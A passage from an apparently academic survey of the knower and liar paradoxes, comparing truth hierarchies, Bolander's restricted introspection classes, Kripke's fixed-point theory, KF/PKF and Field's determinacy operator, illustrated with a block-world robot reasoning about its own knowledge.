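| Soundness | ∀x (Prov(x) → T₁(x)) | L₁ | Proofs in CT, the theory that proves the statement |
| Knower sentence | β, where β ↔ ¬K₁(⌜β⌝) | L₁ | Whether the robot knows β at a higher level |

The hierarchy lets the robot state its ignorance without contradiction. The eight-line derivation began with the robot knowing φ, which is now written K₂(⌜φ⌝). Applying φ to itself yields ¬K₁(⌜φ⌝). The two are compatible because the robot has no L₀ knowledge about the block but has L₁ knowledge about its own ignorance. It can also conclude that it does not know whether the striped block is on the dotted one, and so has a reason to ask. The designer must still exempt logical truths about the block, because these belong to L₀.

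Montague's proof no longer produces a contradiction, for a similar reason. The left column still shows ¬K₁(⌜β⌝). The robot can follow the argument, but β is not a sentence of L₀, so every line of the right column must begin with K₂ instead of K₁. The final line becomes K₂(⌜β⌝) ∧ ¬K₁(⌜β⌝), which is consistent. Mr. X can thus come to know the knower sentence, as long as it denies only a lower kind of knowledge.

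The division into levels restricts statements about soundness most. A robot that reasons in CT can get from "PA proves that this plan works" to "this plan works". But if the proof uses T₁, the statement in the table doesn't justify relying on it. The designer can add a level, but the robot can never prove the soundness of the theory it is currently using.

### Two speakers who comment on each other

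English has one word "true" and no subscripts. A defender of the hierarchy can reply that speakers supply the subscripts tacitly, using higher ones as they reflect on what they have said. Kripke objects that speakers often have no way to choose the right subscript. In one of his examples, someone says that all of President Nixon's statements about Watergate are false. The subscript on "false" has to be higher than the level of every one of those statements. But Nixon may have said that his counsel John Dean was a liar, and the level of that remark depends on what Dean said. A speaker who does not know these facts may choose too low a subscript and leave out some of the statements he meant to include.

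The difficulty is more serious if each man comments on the other. Dean says that all of Nixon's statements about Watergate are false, and Nixon says the same of Dean's. Let Dean's "false" have subscript *i* and Nixon's have subscript *j*. Dean's statement covers Nixon's only if *i* is greater than *j*, while Nixon's covers Dean's only if *j* is greater than *i*, so no choice of levels lets both men say what they mean. The same problem arises for two robots that assess all of each other's reports.

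Yet the truth values can be clear. If Dean has made at least one other true statement about Watergate, Nixon's sweeping statement is false. If everything else Nixon said on the subject is also false, Dean's statement is true. Kripke concludes that a statement's level should depend on the facts about what people have said, rather than being fixed in advance by its form or speaker.

Kripke acknowledges that this flexibility lets ordinary remarks combine into a paradox. Suppose Jones says that most of Nixon's statements about Watergate are false, and says nothing else about it. Suppose also that Nixon's other statements about Watergate are evenly divided between true and false, and that he adds that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Together, the two remarks are paradoxical. Fixed levels rule out such paradoxes whatever anyone says. For a machine that must stay consistent no matter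 what reports it receives, that may matter more than a close fit with English.

### Levels set by context

Some philosophers keep the levels but let the context of an utterance determine them. Kripke suggests that *The liar paradox* (Parsons, 1974) can perhaps be read as defending implicit subscripts of this kind, although Parsons hoped for a theory that would not need explicit ones. Tyler Burge developed this kind of view in 1979. Leonard explains it with a man who believes he is in Room 398 and writes on the board that no sentence on the board in Room 399 is true. He is actually in Room 399, and his sentence is the only one on the board. It seems to have no truth value, so it is not true. But then no sentence on that board is true, which is what he wrote, so his sentence seems to be true after all.

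Burge accepts both conclusions. He treats "true" as an indexical, a word like "now" whose reference depends on the occasion of use. The man's sentence is not trueᵢ, where *i* marks the context in which he wrote it, but it is trueₖ, where *k* marks the later and higher context in which we reflect on it. Gaifman (1992) obtains a similar result by assigning truth values to separate occurrences of a sentence, so that one occurrence can lack a value while another is true.

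Context can meet the objection about unknown levels if it includes facts that the speaker does not know. Context alone does not help with Dean and Nixon, since no pair of subscripts works. Burge can handle their case with his notion of rootedness. A sentence is rooted if, roughly, one can settle its truth value without the kind of trouble that the liar sentence causes. On Leonard's reconstruction, a rootedᵢ sentence φ is trueᵢ if and only if φ, and φ may itself contain "trueᵢ". Dean and Nixon can therefore use the same subscript. Given Dean's other true statement, both of their sweeping statements are rooted, and each covers the other. This solution depends more on rootedness than on context, and Leonard describes rootedness as essentially the same as an idea of Kripke's.

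### "Not true at any level"

A different objection uses the word "any" to generalise over levels. Let ψ be the sentence "ψ is not true at any level". If ψ is true at some level, then it is false. If ψ is true at no level, then it seems to be correct, and we should be able to call it true at some higher level. Burge foresaw this objection and replied, in a passage that Leonard quotes, "Our theory is a theory of 'true', not 'true at a level'." On his account, a speaker cannot generalise over the subscripts, which only label the effects of context.

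Leonard answers that ordinary speakers can produce the sentence without subscripts. The man in Room 399 could have written that the sentence on the board "is not true in any context", or that it is not true however one looks at it. This seems a fair reply to the claim that such sentences are not English, but it does not yet establish a contradiction. For each *i*, Leonard's formal derivation starts from the claim that "ψ is not trueᵢ" is true at level *i* + 1 and infers that ψ itself is true at that level. But ψ combines all of these denials. As with the sequence about snow, they can all count as true only at a level that comes after every *i*, which is outside the range of "any level".

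A contextualist can therefore say that "any context" is itself limited by context. In *The Liar in Context*, Glanzberg (2001) makes a related expansion central to the paradox, arguing that for any context there must be another in which a strictly wider range of truth conditions is available. In his dissertation, *The Paradox of the Liar and the Problem of Context*, he adds that an inference can cause this change by introducing a new term into the conversation, here the term for a sentence's expressing a proposition. But "for any context there is a wider one" also generalises over contexts. If such generalisations are always limited, the theory cannot state its own main principle without a limit.

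Burge's ban on generalising over subscripts would be hard to maintain in a machine. A program that raises a subscript each time it reflects on its own conclusions has to store that subscript, and a language with codes can then refer to it. The designer might replace the separate knowledge predicates with one two-place predicate, K(i, x), for "the robot knows x at level i". This allows the sentence "there is no level at which I know anything about the striped block". If the designer restricts each level to sentences that mention only lower levels, the new sentence belongs to none of them. The robot could assert it without contradiction, but it would not count as known at any level.

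## Restricting which sentences the system may reason about

A hierarchy avoids contradictions by changing the language. A designer can also avoid them by keeping classical logic and a single predicate K, and adding the introspection principles only for some sentences. The knower sentence β then stays in the language, but the theory has no axiom "if Kβ, then β", so Montague's proof fails at its second step. The difficulty is finding a class of sentences that is wide enough to be useful and can be proved safe.

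### Regular sentences

Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque found the first such class in 1988. Its members are the *regular* sentences, which Bolander defines in three clauses:

- Every atomic formula without K is regular.
- If φ and ψ are regular, so are ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ and ∀x φ.
- If φ is regular, so is Kφ.

K therefore applies only to the code of a particular regular formula, never to a variable. "The robot knows that it does not know that the striped block is on the white one" is regular. The ignorance statement is not regular because it contains Kx. The knower sentence that the diagonal lemma produces is not regular either.

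Des Rivières and Levesque proved that Q remains consistent if one adds either A1 to A4 or A2 to A6 for all regular sentences. Montague and Thomason showed that these combinations are inconsistent without the restriction. The consistency proof translates a modal logic, in which K is an operator, into predicate logic. Every regular sentence has a counterpart in the operator language, which explains both why the class is safe and why it gains so little over that language. The robot still cannot reason with a general statement about what it knows.

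Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus extended the result in 1998 to a class they called RPQ, for "regular formulas with propositional quantification". They added a predicate P, meant to pick out sentences, and allowed formulas of the form "for every x, if P(x), then ...". Bolander gives the example "the user believes that the system utters only what it believes", which is not regular but belongs to RPQ once P restricts the quantifier.

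How much this adds depends on which sentences satisfy P, and Bolander points out that the axioms don't specify them. If none do, every statement about "all x such that P(x)" is trivially true, and the new theorem follows almost immediately from the old one. He grants that Morreau and Kraus did not intend this, and that some sentences satisfy P in their model. When Bolander proves the theorem again by another method, exactly the regular sentences satisfy P, so "everything the system utters" means "every regular sentence the system utters".

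Bolander also shows that the truth schema is safe for some sentences in which Kx occurs without P, as long as Kx is not in the scope of a negation. "The robot knows something about love" qualifies, but "the robot knows nothing about love" does not. This wider class is less useful than it looks, because A2, A5 and A7 all involve negations and so do not follow for the whole class. Allowing Kx to be negated would let in knower sentences. For example, let ψ be ∃x (A(x) ∧ ¬Kx), where A holds only of ψ. Then ψ is true exactly if the robot does not know ψ.

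### Dependency graphs

A translation from modal logic can only reach sentences that the modal logic can express. Bolander therefore uses a different method, based on a *dependency graph*. Its nodes are the sentences of the language, and its edges (arrows) run from each sentence to the sentences on which its truth depends:

- from φ ∧ ψ to φ and to ψ;
- from ¬φ to φ;
- from ∀x φ(x) to φ(t), for every term t;
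- from Kφ to φ.

A sentence is self-referential if one can follow edges from it and return to it. Take the ignorance statement φ, written with "and" and "not" as ∀x ¬(About(x, striped) ∧ Kx). One of its paths is

φ → ¬(About(⌜φ⌝, striped) ∧ Kφ) → About(⌜φ⌝, striped) ∧ Kφ → Kφ → φ,

where the arrows stand for edges. The first three edges each lead to a sentence with fewer connectives. Only the last, from Kφ to φ, leads back up to a more complex one. The same holds throughout the graph. Without the edges from Kφ to φ, every path would end at an atomic sentence, so every infinite path uses such edges infinitely often.

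A graph without infinite paths cannot produce a paradox, because one can assign truth values starting from the ends of the paths. Sentences with no outgoing edges get their values first, then sentences whose edges all lead to sentences that already have values, and so on. If some sentence never received a value, one of its edges would lead to another sentence without a value. The same would be true of that sentence, and following these edges would give an infinite path.

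In the resulting model, Kφ and φ have the same truth value wherever the graph has an edge from Kφ to φ. The truth schema therefore holds for those sentences φ, and it implies all seven introspection principles if the class is closed under "not", "and" and K. A class is safe if no infinite path remains after deleting the edges from Kφ to φ for every φ outside the class.

This test is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding paradox. The liar sentence and the sentence "this sentence is true" have the same graph, a single node with an edge to itself, yet only the liar sentence is paradoxical. Checking only for cycles would miss some paradoxes. In Yablo's paradox, each sentence in an infinite list states that all the later ones are untrue. The graph has no cycles, but no assignment of truth values is consistent.

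### Two consistency theorems

Bolander's first main theorem concerns *grounded* sentences, in which Kx occurs only inside a sentence that appears only as a code. He proves that Q is consistent with any selection of the introspection principles, and with the truth schema, applied to all grounded sentences. This holds because every infinite path contains an edge from some Kφ to an ungrounded φ, and the restriction deletes exactly those edges.

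All regular sentences are grounded, and so are some sentences about knowledge in general. Let φ be the ignorance statement, "the robot knows nothing about the striped block", and let Kφ be "the robot knows that it knows nothing about the striped block". Oddly, Kφ is grounded although φ is not, because Kφ contains φ only as a code. A designer may therefore apply the principles to Kφ but not to φ. A robot with the axiom Kφ then has no axiom "if Kφ, then φ", so it cannot conclude that it does not know where the block is.

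Bolander notes that adding even one ungrounded sentence to the class creates a cycle. For his second main theorem, he therefore removes edges that don't affect truth values. If one part of a conjunction is false, the conjunction is false regardless of the other part, so the edge to the other part doesn't affect its value. He first computes all the values that can be settled this way, using a construction close to Kripke's least fixed point, and then deletes every edge from a sentence whose value is settled.

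The second theorem covers *protected* sentences. In a protected sentence, Kx occurs only inside formulas of the form ∀x (ρ(x) → ...), where ρ is a formula that picks out a set of regular sentences in Q. If we replace x by the code of a sentence that is not regular, Q refutes ρ for that code, which settles the value of the conditional and ends the path. If we replace x by the code of a regular sentence, the path can continue, but not forever, because no infinite path passes through a regular sentence. The knower sentence is not protected, because the formula that restricts its quantifier picks out the knower sentence itself.

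The table shows which of Bolander's eight sample sentences each theorem covers.

| Sample sentence | Des Rivières and Levesque (regular) | First theorem (grounded) | Second theorem (protected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The robot knows that the black block is on the floor. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The robot knows that it does not know that the striped block is on the white one. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. The robot knows that it does not know whether the striped block is on the floor. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
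| 4. The robot knows that it knows nothing about the striped block. | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Ole knows that Bill knows everything that Sue knows about cool jazz. | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6. John knows that Bill knows something that John does not. | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7. The sentence φ is common knowledge in a group. | No | No | If φ is regular |
| 8. The robot never knows both a sentence and its negation. | No | No | Only in a restricted form |

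Morreau and Kraus's theorem covers the first three sentences, and Bolander shows how to rewrite the fifth with P so that the theorem covers it too. Both of Bolander's own theorems cover sentences 4 to 6 as written. If one removes the first "knows that", neither theorem covers them, but the second does if one also restricts their quantifiers to regular sentences.

The seventh, common knowledge, means that everyone in the group knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. "The emperor is naked" is regular, so agents can reason about whether it is common knowledge. The theorem does not cover "This sentence is not common knowledge", which leads to the same contradiction as the knower sentence.

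### Repairing the ignorance statement

Bolander repairs the ignorance statement in two stages. He calls a sentence *objective* if it does not contain K. A program can check this, so Q has a formula Obj(x) for it. The first repair is

∀x (About(x, striped) ∧ Obj(x) → ¬Kx).

This statement contains K, so it is not objective. That removes the self-reference, because if we apply the statement to itself, Q refutes the condition Obj and nothing follows about whether the robot knows the statement.

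The repaired statement still conflicts with A3, as the original did, because tautologies such as "the striped block is on the floor or it is not" are objective too. The second repair therefore applies only to *literals*, which are atomic sentences and their negations:

∀x (About(x, striped) ∧ Obj(x) ∧ Lit(x) → ¬Kx).

The robot can now infer that it does not know whether the striped block is on the floor and does not know that the black block is on it, so it has a reason to ask. The tautology no longer causes trouble, because it is not a literal. The new statement is also protected, since every objective sentence is regular.

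Two smaller conflicts remain. "Striped = striped" is an atomic sentence and a theorem of Q, so the robot knows it by A3. The designer can fix this by excluding equations from Lit, but general laws are harder to deal with. A robot that knows that no two things are on each other can take the striped block as both things and infer that the striped block is not on itself, which is a literal about the striped block. Knowledge about all blocks includes knowledge about this one, so the designer has to specify more exactly which facts the robot lacks.

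The second theorem also leaves open whether one can add the repaired ignorance statement itself as something the robot knows. It shows only that one can apply the principles to the statement without contradiction. In the model used to prove the theorem, the robot knows exactly those protected sentences that are true. The striped block is either on the floor or not, so the robot knows which, and the ignorance statement is false in that model.

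Showing that requires a model in which the robot does not know every truth. A natural choice is a model with several possible situations that agree on arithmetic but differ on where the striped block is. The robot knows a sentence if it is true in all of them. Bolander's argument seems to carry over, since the arithmetic that cuts off the infinite paths is the same in every situation, but his theorem does not cover this case.

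### The other test statements

The consistency statement needs a similar restriction. With Reg(x) for "x codes a regular sentence", it becomes

∀x ∀y (Neg(x, y) ∧ Reg(x) ∧ Reg(y) → ¬(Kx ∧ Ky)).

This sentence is protected, and it is true in the model because a sentence and its negation are never both true there. So the designer can safely add it here and let the robot know it. Bolander expects such restricted versions to be enough in many cases, such as when an agent claims to have no contradictory beliefs about Malaysia.

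A1 and A2 give the soundness statement for one protected sentence at a time. A single general statement needs a truth predicate, which the second theorem allows because it covers the truth schema. Bolander's K takes the knower's name as an argument, so we can treat truth as what an additional, omniscient agent knows. "Every regular sentence that I know is true" then becomes ∀x (Reg(x) → (Kx → True(x))), which is protected.

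All this assumes that K is a new predicate whose meaning comes only from the axioms. If K instead means provability in PA, Löb's theorem limits A1 even for regular sentences such as 0 = 1, so excluding pathological sentences does not help.

The robot can express the knower sentence, but no principle applies to it. The theory leaves open whether the robot knows it.

### Is the class chosen only to avoid trouble?

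Bolander defends excluding pathologically self-referential sentences by arguing that an agent has no particularly good reason to reason about them and that nothing useful can come of it. Excluding them therefore gives up less than weakening the logic or changing the principles for every sentence. This is a reply to the concern that the definition of "protected" may look as if it was picked solely to avoid contradictions, since a class picked that way would explain nothing. The graphs support his reply by giving a separate reason for the exclusion, which is that the truth value of the knower sentence depends only on itself.

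The restriction handles the knower sentence well, but it also excludes harmless sentences. Suppose Alice knows that Bob knows nothing about the striped block. The sentence "Bob knows nothing about the striped block" is not regular, because it generalises over Bob's knowledge. If the robot claims to know everything Alice knows, and its designer has restricted that claim to regular sentences, the claim does not cover this sentence. Dean's and Nixon's sweeping remarks about each other have the same problem, since neither is regular and so neither covers the other. Bolander observes that the regular and protected sentences form something like two levels. His approach keeps one predicate K, but it loses some of the same generality as a hierarchy does.

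Replacing "regular" with "grounded" in the definition of protected sentences is not enough to recover this generality. Bolander reports that the second theorem would then fail, as the following example shows. A variant of the diagonal lemma gives a sentence γ of the form ∀x (ρ(x) → ¬Kx) in which ρ picks out only the sentence Kγ, so γ is equivalent to ¬KKγ. Since Kγ is grounded, γ would count as protected. The truth schema would then make KKγ equivalent to Kγ, and Kγ equivalent to γ, so γ would be equivalent to its own negation.

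There is also no best class. Some sets of instances of the principles are as large as they can be without contradiction, but Bolander cites a 1992 result by Vann McGee that no such set has axioms that a program could list. Bolander concludes that one should look for a class that contains the statements one needs, rather than for the largest class.

A designer who adopts the protected sentences must also be able to recognise them. A program can tell whether a sentence is regular or grounded by scanning it and any sentences whose codes it contains. But no program can settle in every case the arithmetical question of whether a formula ρ picks out only regular sentences. The designer can avoid this question by writing Reg(x) into every quantifier that governs Kx.

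## Leaving some sentences without a truth value

Bolander sorts sentences into classes by their form. Kripke argues that no sorting by form can work for truth, because Dean's remark about Nixon may be true, false or paradoxical depending on what Nixon has said. He keeps every sentence and a single truth predicate, and lets some sentences be neither true nor false. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, he treats a sentence as an attempt to make a statement. A sentence is meaningful if there are circumstances in which the attempt would succeed, even if it actually fails. Others had suggested such truth-value gaps, but Kripke complained that almost none of them had specified a language precisely enough to count as a theory. His own construction determines which sentences have a truth value.

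### The strong Kleene rules

A predicate with gaps has an extension, the set of things of which it is true, and an antiextension, the set of things of which it is false. It is undefined for everything else. To evaluate longer sentences, Kripke uses the *strong Kleene logic*, named after the logician Stephen Kleene:

- ¬A is true if A is false, false if A is true, and otherwise undefined.
- "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise undefined.
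- "A and B" is false if at least one part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise undefined.
- ∃x A(x) behaves like a long "or", and ∀x A(x) like a long "and".

"If A then B" abbreviates "not A, or B". A compound sentence has a truth value whenever its defined parts are enough to determine one, so "2 + 3 = 5, or the liar sentence" is true. Kripke denies that "undefined" is a third truth value. He compares leaving a sentence undefined to using a function that yields no number for some inputs, which nobody regards as a change in arithmetic.

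### Five sentences, stage by stage

At stage 0 the truth predicate T is undefined for every sentence. At each later stage, T is true of the sentences that were true at the previous stage, and false of those that were false. The table shows this process for five sentences.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 2 + 3 = 5. | True | True | True | True |
| 2. Sentence 1 is true. | Undefined | True | True | True |
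| 3. Sentence 3 is not true. | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| 4. Sentence 4 is true. | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| 5. At least one of sentences 2 to 5 is true. | Undefined | Undefined | True | True |

Sentence 1 does not contain T, so arithmetic gives it a truth value immediately. Sentence 2 gets one a stage later, when T applies to sentence 1. Sentence 5 gets one only after sentence 2 does. One true instance is then enough, even though sentence 5 also covers the liar and itself.

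Sentence 3 is the liar sentence. Since it is undefined at stage 0, T is undefined for it at stage 1. The claim that it is true is therefore undefined, and so is the negation of that claim, which is the liar sentence itself. The same happens at every later stage. Sentence 4, often called the truth-teller, also never gets a value, for the same reason.

### Why the process ends

Under the strong Kleene rules, if a compound sentence already has a truth value, giving a value to an undefined part never changes the compound's value. This property is called *monotonicity*. The interpretation of T at stage 0 is empty, so any interpretation at stage 1 extends it. By monotonicity, every sentence that was true or false at stage 0 keeps its value at stage 1, so T at stage 2 extends T at stage 1, and so on.

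Some sentences get a truth value only after all the finite stages. In Kripke's sequence about snow, each sentence becomes true one stage after its predecessor. Evaluating the claim that all of them are true therefore requires a stage ω, where T combines everything settled at the finite stages. The construction then continues with ω + 1 and further ordinals.

The process must eventually stop, because each stage that changes anything gives a value to at least one new sentence, and there are more ordinals to number the stages than there are sentences in the language. Once a stage changes nothing, T has reached a *fixed point*, where φ and T⌜φ⌝ always have the same value. Tarski's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns languages in which every sentence is true or false.

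Kripke calls a sentence *grounded* if it has a value in this least fixed point. Whether a sentence is grounded in this sense depends on the facts, whereas Bolander's grounded sentences can be recognised from their form. Suppose α is the earliest stage at which a true statement by Dean about Watergate gets its value. Nixon's claim that everything Dean says about Watergate is false then becomes false at stage α + 1. If Nixon's other statements on the subject are all false, Dean's matching claim about Nixon becomes true at some later stage, without either man having to choose a subscript.

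Starting with T true of the truth-teller, instead of undefined, leads to another fixed point, in which the truth-teller is true, and a different start makes it false. Kripke calls a sentence *paradoxical* if it has no truth value in any fixed point, as is the case with the liar. A designer who wants to avoid arbitrary choices has reason to prefer the least fixed point, but no program can compute it. For the language of arithmetic, Kripke reports that the process stops only at the first nonrecursive ordinal, the first one too large for a program to describe, so a robot has to work from axioms instead.

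### KF: axioms in classical logic

Solomon Feferman's theory *KF*, for Kripke-Feferman, extends PA and keeps classical logic. To do so, it relies on what Kripke called closing off the truth predicate, which means making T false of every sentence outside its extension. T then has no gaps. As *Modal definability in Kripke's theory of truth* (2024) points out, falsity needs no predicate of its own, since a false sentence is one whose negation is true. KF therefore has one axiom for when a compound is true and another for when its negation is. Some examples are:

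T⌜¬¬A⌝ ↔ T⌜A⌝

T⌜A ∧ B⌝ ↔ T⌜A⌝ ∧ T⌜B⌝

T⌜¬(A ∧ B)⌝ ↔ T⌜¬A⌝ ∨ T⌜¬B⌝

T⌜T⌜A⌝⌝ ↔ T⌜A⌝

T⌜¬T⌜A⌝⌝ ↔ T⌜¬A⌝

KF lacks the axiom T⌜¬A⌝ ↔ ¬T⌜A⌝, which CT has for the sentences of PA. Without it, a sentence and its negation can both fail to be true. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) restates Feferman's theorem that a set of sentences is a fixed point if and only if KF holds of the natural numbers when T applies to the members of that set. KF therefore describes all the fixed points, not only the least one.

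Basic KF also allows a sentence and its negation both to be true, as *The Modal Logics of Kripke-Feferman Truth* (2020) notes. The consistent version adds an axiom against this. With λ for the liar sentence, so that λ ↔ ¬T⌜λ⌝, it proves:

1. T⌜λ⌝ → T⌜¬T⌜λ⌝⌝. The axioms carry the equivalence of the two sentences inside T.
2. T⌜¬T⌜λ⌝⌝ → T⌜¬λ⌝. The last axiom displayed above.
3. ¬T⌜λ⌝. By 1 and 2, T⌜λ⌝ would make both λ and ¬λ true.
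4. λ. From 3 and the definition of λ.

The theory proves the liar sentence λ and also that λ is not true. This is consistent, but odd in a theory of truth. Castaldo and Stern (2020) point out in *KF, PKF, and Reinhardt's Program* that even basic KF, without the added axiom, proves that either λ holds and is not true, or λ fails and is true. *Comparing truth theories based on Weak and Strong Kleene logic* (2018) shows how to move between the two cases. If T satisfies the consistent version, then the set of sentences whose negations are not in T satisfies a version in which every sentence or its negation is true, and the second case holds there.

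William Reinhardt suggested in the 1980s treating KF as a tool and trusting φ only if KF proves T⌜φ⌝. A robot that followed this policy would never assert the liar sentence. But Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten objected that some of KF's axioms fail the test. For example, the axiom "Every sentence is true if and only if its double negation is true" has no value in the least fixed point, because its instance for λ has none. The robot would therefore be relying on principles that it should not trust under its own policy.

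### PKF: reasoning with the gaps

Halbach and Horsten's alternative, *PKF* (Partial Kripke-Feferman), uses partial logic for the reasoning as well. Its rules of inference let one infer T⌜φ⌝ from φ, and φ from T⌜φ⌝, for every sentence φ. One may therefore infer ¬λ from λ, and λ from ¬λ. This leads to no contradiction, because PKF has no general law that φ or ¬φ holds, and hence no rule for concluding ¬φ just because ¬φ follows from φ.

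Feferman complained that "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on" in such logics. Strong Kleene logic has no logical truths, since even "if φ then φ" is undefined when φ is. But the classical rules for negation still hold for arithmetical sentences, as Stern (2015) explains in *Necessities and Necessary Truths. Proof-theoretically*. They would also hold for sentences about blocks if the designer added the assumption that each of them is true or false, so the robot could plan its moves in the usual way.

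PKF also offers an answer to the objection against Reinhardt. Castaldo and Stern look at inferences rather than single sentences. They show that KF proves "if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true" for exactly the inferences derivable in a matching version of PKF, provided the two theories have suitable amounts of induction. A designer can then use KF to search for a conclusion and rewrite the derivation in PKF, so that no step depends on a sentence without a truth value.

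### "Everything I know" with an operator and a truth predicate

A knowledge operator K cannot by itself express "everything I know". Similarly, Halbach and Welch point out in *Necessities and necessary truths* (2009) that a necessity operator gives no straightforward way to say in first-order logic that all laws of physics are necessary. Kripke suggested combining the operator with a truth predicate, so that "the robot knows x" becomes K T(x), "the robot knows that x is true".

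He also offered T(⌜Kx⌝), "it is true that the robot knows x", and thought this version generally better, especially for attitudes such as belief. The two versions can differ when x is identified by a description. Because Alice is reliable, a robot may know that her last remark is true without knowing what she said. K T(x) may then hold with x described as "Alice's last remark", even though the robot does not know x itself. The difference disappears when the robot identifies sentences by their codes.

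To interpret K, one takes a set of possible situations that agree on arithmetic but differ on other facts, such as where the striped block is. Kφ is true if φ is true in every situation that the robot cannot rule out, false if φ is false in at least one of them, and otherwise undefined. One then builds T in all the situations at once. Kripke only sketched this idea. Halbach and Welch developed it for necessity and proved that true sentences stay true when one replaces a necessity predicate with "necessarily true".

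Stern obtained a similar result for axioms. His theory lets one infer from "x is necessary" that x is true and that it is necessary that x is necessary. It also lets one infer from "x is not necessary" that it is necessary that x is not necessary. If "necessary" is read as "known", these are A1, A6 and A7 as rules of inference. The classical versions of A1 and A7 are inconsistent with A3 and A4, even without A6.

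The knower sentence β, which is equivalent to ¬K T(⌜β⌝), shows why the contradiction disappears. If the robot knows β, then β is true, so the robot does not know β. A classical reasoner concludes that the robot does not know β, which is the last line in the left column of Montague's proof. But this step assumes that "the robot knows β" is either true or false, which is not assumed in PKF. The proof of Perlis's theorem against combining K with a truth predicate uses the same step.

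Halbach and Welch take the reduction to show that one can do without the predicate, whereas *Modality and axiomatic theories of truth I* reads Kripke as vindicating predicates. A designer can use the result either way but has to be more careful in classical logic, where the robot may know that the liar sentence is not true without knowing that that sentence's negation is true. For a similar reason, *Modality and axiomatic theories of truth II* adds a separate predicate for possibility to its classical theory.

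### The four test statements with gaps

The next table compares the partial reading with the closed-off reading that KF describes. Bolander restricts the ignorance statement to literals without K, and here the literals must also be without T. In the third column, Prov(x) means that x is provable in PKF, and in the fourth, that x is provable in the consistent version of KF.

| Statement | Form | With gaps | Closed off |
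|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | ∀x (About(x, striped) ∧ Obj(x) ∧ Lit(x) → ¬K T(x)) | True if the situations differ enough | Likewise |
| Consistency | ∀x ∀y (Neg(x, y) → ¬(K T(x) ∧ K T(y))) | Undefined | True |
| Soundness | ∀x (Prov(x) → T(x)) | True, but PKF cannot prove it | False |
| Knower sentence | β, where β ↔ ¬K T(⌜β⌝) | Undefined | Holds, but T⌜β⌝ is false |

Soundness is easier to express with gaps than with levels. Every theorem of PKF is true in the fixed point, and T covers sentences that contain T, so the language can express the soundness of PKF without a further truth predicate. The consistent version of KF, however, refutes the statement that everything it proves is true, because it proves λ, can verify that it does, and also proves that λ is not true.

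If some sentences have no truth value, the general consistency statement is not true, because its instance for λ is undefined. Both "the robot knows λ" and "the robot knows ¬λ" are undefined. No instance is false, but a universal statement with an undefined instance is not true. "Whatever I know is true" and "I know everything Alice knows" have the same problem. The designer can restrict these statements to sentences without T, or replace them with rules. The rule "from 'Alice knows x', infer 'I know x'" can hold for every x, including "Bob knows nothing about the striped block", which Bolander's restriction to regular sentences left out.

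### What the theory cannot say about the liar

The construction never makes the liar sentence λ true, but one cannot truly state this in the same language, because ¬T⌜λ⌝ ("the liar sentence is not true") is undefined, just as λ is. Kripke acknowledges the problem, writing that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us." He describes the construction using set theory in a classical metalanguage, a language for talking about the first one, and only there can one say that the liar is not true. He suggests that such remarks belong to a later stage of language, when speakers reflect on how their word "true" got its meaning.

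Adding a predicate for "undefined" does not solve the problem, because the language could then express "this sentence is either false or undefined", which is true if it is false or undefined, and neither false nor undefined if it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a *revenge problem*. Whatever status a theory gives the liar, one can use that status to construct a new liar. Closing off T does not solve it either. The consistent version of KF proves ¬T⌜λ⌝, but its T describes the fixed point before it was closed off. Expressing truth for KF's own classical language requires a new predicate.

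The revenge objection matters particularly for limit statements. If a user asks a robot that reasons in PKF whether λ is true, the robot cannot answer "yes", "no", or "neither". It can decline to answer, but it would also decline if it had not finished the proof.

### Field's conditional and determinacy operator

Hartry Field proposed a remedy in 2003 and developed it in his book *Saving Truth from Paradox* (2008). He keeps the single truth predicate and the gaps, and adds a new conditional, written here as ⇒. He interprets it by running Kripke's construction repeatedly. On the first run, every sentence of the form φ ⇒ ψ is undefined. On the next run, it is true if ψ was at least as close to truth as φ on the run before (in the order false, undefined, true), and false otherwise. After infinitely many runs, φ ⇒ ψ keeps a value if the comparison has settled and is undefined if it has not. A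 sentence finally counts as true if it is true on every run from some point on.

Since φ and T⌜φ⌝ have the same value on every run, T⌜φ⌝ ⇒ φ and its converse are true for all φ, including λ. The new conditional also makes some general limit statements true. If the runs take place in all possible situations at once, "Whatever I know is true", written ∀x (K T(x) ⇒ T(x)), is true because T(x) is always at least as close to truth as K T(x).

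Field uses the conditional to define an operator D, "determinately":

Dφ is φ ∧ ¬(φ ⇒ ¬φ).

Because λ and ¬λ are both undefined, λ ⇒ ¬λ is true. Dλ is therefore false, and the robot can say that neither the liar nor its negation is determinately true. It can also say that it never determinately knows both a sentence and its negation, which comes close to the consistency statement.

The operator D ("determinately") allows a new liar, λ₁: "This sentence is not determinately true." Its value alternates between true and undefined from run to run and never settles, so the robot cannot say that λ₁ is not determinately true. It can say that λ₁ is not determinately determinately true. The next liar needs a third D, and the sequence continues through the infinite ordinals. Critics see Tarski's levels returning as repeated Ds. Field can answer that all the Ds belong to one language with one truth predicate,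 so the robot can classify each new liar without switching languages. However, the robot still has no single word for what is wrong with all the liars.

A second difficulty is that set theory precisely defines "true on every run from some point on", and every sentence either has that property or lacks it. If Field's language could express the property for its own sentences, a sentence saying that it lacks the property would be contradictory. Field replies that the notion describes a mathematical model, whose objects form a set, so it should not be confused with truth about everything there is. Agustín Rayo and Philip Welch challenged this reply in *Field on Revenge* (2007), using higher-order logic, which has variables for properties as well as for objects.

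Field's conditional also limits everyday reasoning. Let κ be equivalent to T⌜κ⌝ ⇒ 0 = 1, a version of Curry's paradox. The truth schema gives κ ⇒ (κ ⇒ 0 = 1). If one could shorten this to κ ⇒ 0 = 1, then κ would follow, and with it 0 = 1. Field therefore has to give up the rule that leads from φ ⇒ (φ ⇒ ψ) to φ ⇒ ψ, although the rule still holds for sentences that are either true or false. A robot that uses this conditional must check whether its sentences have truth values before it uses the same assumption twice.

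## Accepting contradictions without letting everything follow

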